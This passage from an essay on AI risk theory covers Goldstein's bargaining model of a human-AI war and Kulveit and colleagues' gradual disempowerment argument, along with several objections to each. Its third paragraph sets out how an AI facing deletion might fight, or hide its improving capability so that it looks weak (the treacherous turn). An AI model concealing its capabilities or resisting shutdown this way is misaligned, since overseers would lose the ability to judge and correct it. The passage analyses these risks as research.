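If people keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this year. Next year the AIs will accept nothing worse than they could expect from war. If the AIs' chance of winning has risen to 40%, they will demand at least 0.32. That leaves people with up to 0.68, for a total of up to 1.68 over the two years, which is better than fighting now. But if the AIs' chance has risen to 90%, people can get at most 1.28 over the two years by keeping the peace, so they do better to fight this year. The two choices are equal when the AIs' chance next year is 52%.

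These numbers overstate what people would lose by attacking a truly weak AI early, since they could just switch it off. If they lost only 2% of the resources by doing so, switching it off would be worth about 1.94, and they should do it if they expected the AIs' chance next year to rise above about 7.5%. A weak start can therefore make people quicker to act, as long as they recognise the threat.

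The AIs would like to promise not to use their future strength, but nobody could hold them to it. An AI that expects people to delete it has nothing to lose by fighting, even with a 1% chance of winning. If it can hide how quickly it is improving, it does better to look weak for as long as possible. This is the treacherous turn again, but now people's readiness to act early makes it more attractive.

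Goldstein thinks that sudden jumps in AI capability would be particularly dangerous, because people and an AI may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually. He suggests capping improvements in capability. Some disputes would be difficult even then, because settling them changes each side's strength in the next round of bargaining. Agreeing to an off switch would make the AI weaker, for example, and being allowed to improve itself would make it stronger.

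People and AIs might also disagree about who would win a war between them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Goldstein expects some people to assume humans would certainly win because they can't imagine an AI as anything but an obedient servant. The belief that every new AI has zero strength could encourage this mistake.

When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and humanity go to war?* online, one reader objected that an AI disaster might be less like a war between rivals than like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. This objection is fair for an AI far stronger than people, a case Goldstein excludes. It is less convincing for a weak AI that, unlike a hurricane, still needs something from people, such as electricity.

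### Power that people hand over

In all these accounts the AI gains power by outwitting, robbing or bargaining with people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes another route, in which people hand over more and more of their work and decisions because AIs do them better or more cheaply. No AI has to plan a takeover, and there may be no identifiable day when people lost power.

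According to the argument, companies, governments and culture serve people as well as they do partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If most of a company's workers refuse to come in, or most of a government's soldiers refuse to shoot, its leaders have to take their objections into account. If AIs can do the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, people lose much of this influence, even if nobody repeals a law or cancels an election.

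Governments that live on oil revenue are a familiar comparison, since they can often ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. Competition makes it hard to resist replacing people with AI. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals may worry about a neighbour with faster AI generals. The effects can also spread, because companies that no longer depend on people may use their money to influence what governments do and what people read.

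An AI's starting strength hardly matters when people choose to give it power. It could begin with no money, no access and no ability to take anything, and still end up running a bank because the bank's owners put it in charge. Gans's jungle excludes this case because it doesn't allow gifts. A test of whether the AI can take what people won't give would also miss this gain in power, because the owners gave it willingly.

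One objection is that the owners could take back the AI's control of the bank. By the earlier test for lent access, the AI has no strength if the owners can dismiss it, and at first they can. But after twenty years they may have no staff who understand the bank, and the other banks may trade too fast for any human manager to follow. The owners would still have the right to dismiss the AI, but doing so would ruin them.

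Another objection is that AIs that do what people want would protect people's interests, including their interest in staying in charge. Someone worried about losing influence could ask their AI what to do. This would probably help with some of the problem. But even if each AI served its owner faithfully, the owners might compete in ways that left them all worse off, just as a lawsuit can leave both clients poorer even when their lawyers are honest. To prevent this, the AIs would have to help their owners reach and enforce agreements, which they might be good at.

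People might also keep their influence without working, as pensioners do. Politicians pay close attention to pensioners because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners rely on courts, police forces and tax offices run by other people, some of whom are their children. No country has had AIs run all of these, so it isn't clear whether pensioners' votes would still count for as much if one did.

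If institutions adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, people have more time to notice what is happening and change course. That time doesn't help if each step looks sensible by itself and makes the next one harder to refuse. But slow adoption does let people learn from the first companies and countries to go too far, which they couldn't do after a sudden takeover.

Finally, some people don't think such a future would necessarily be bad. If AIs grew rich by offering better services at fair prices, they wouldn't have stolen from anyone, and people might live comfortably alongside them. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several meanings of disempowerment and argues that many of them fall well short of an existential catastrophe. A retired couple who let their daughter manage their money give up some power and may be glad to, but they depend on her still caring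 about them when they can no longer check the accounts.
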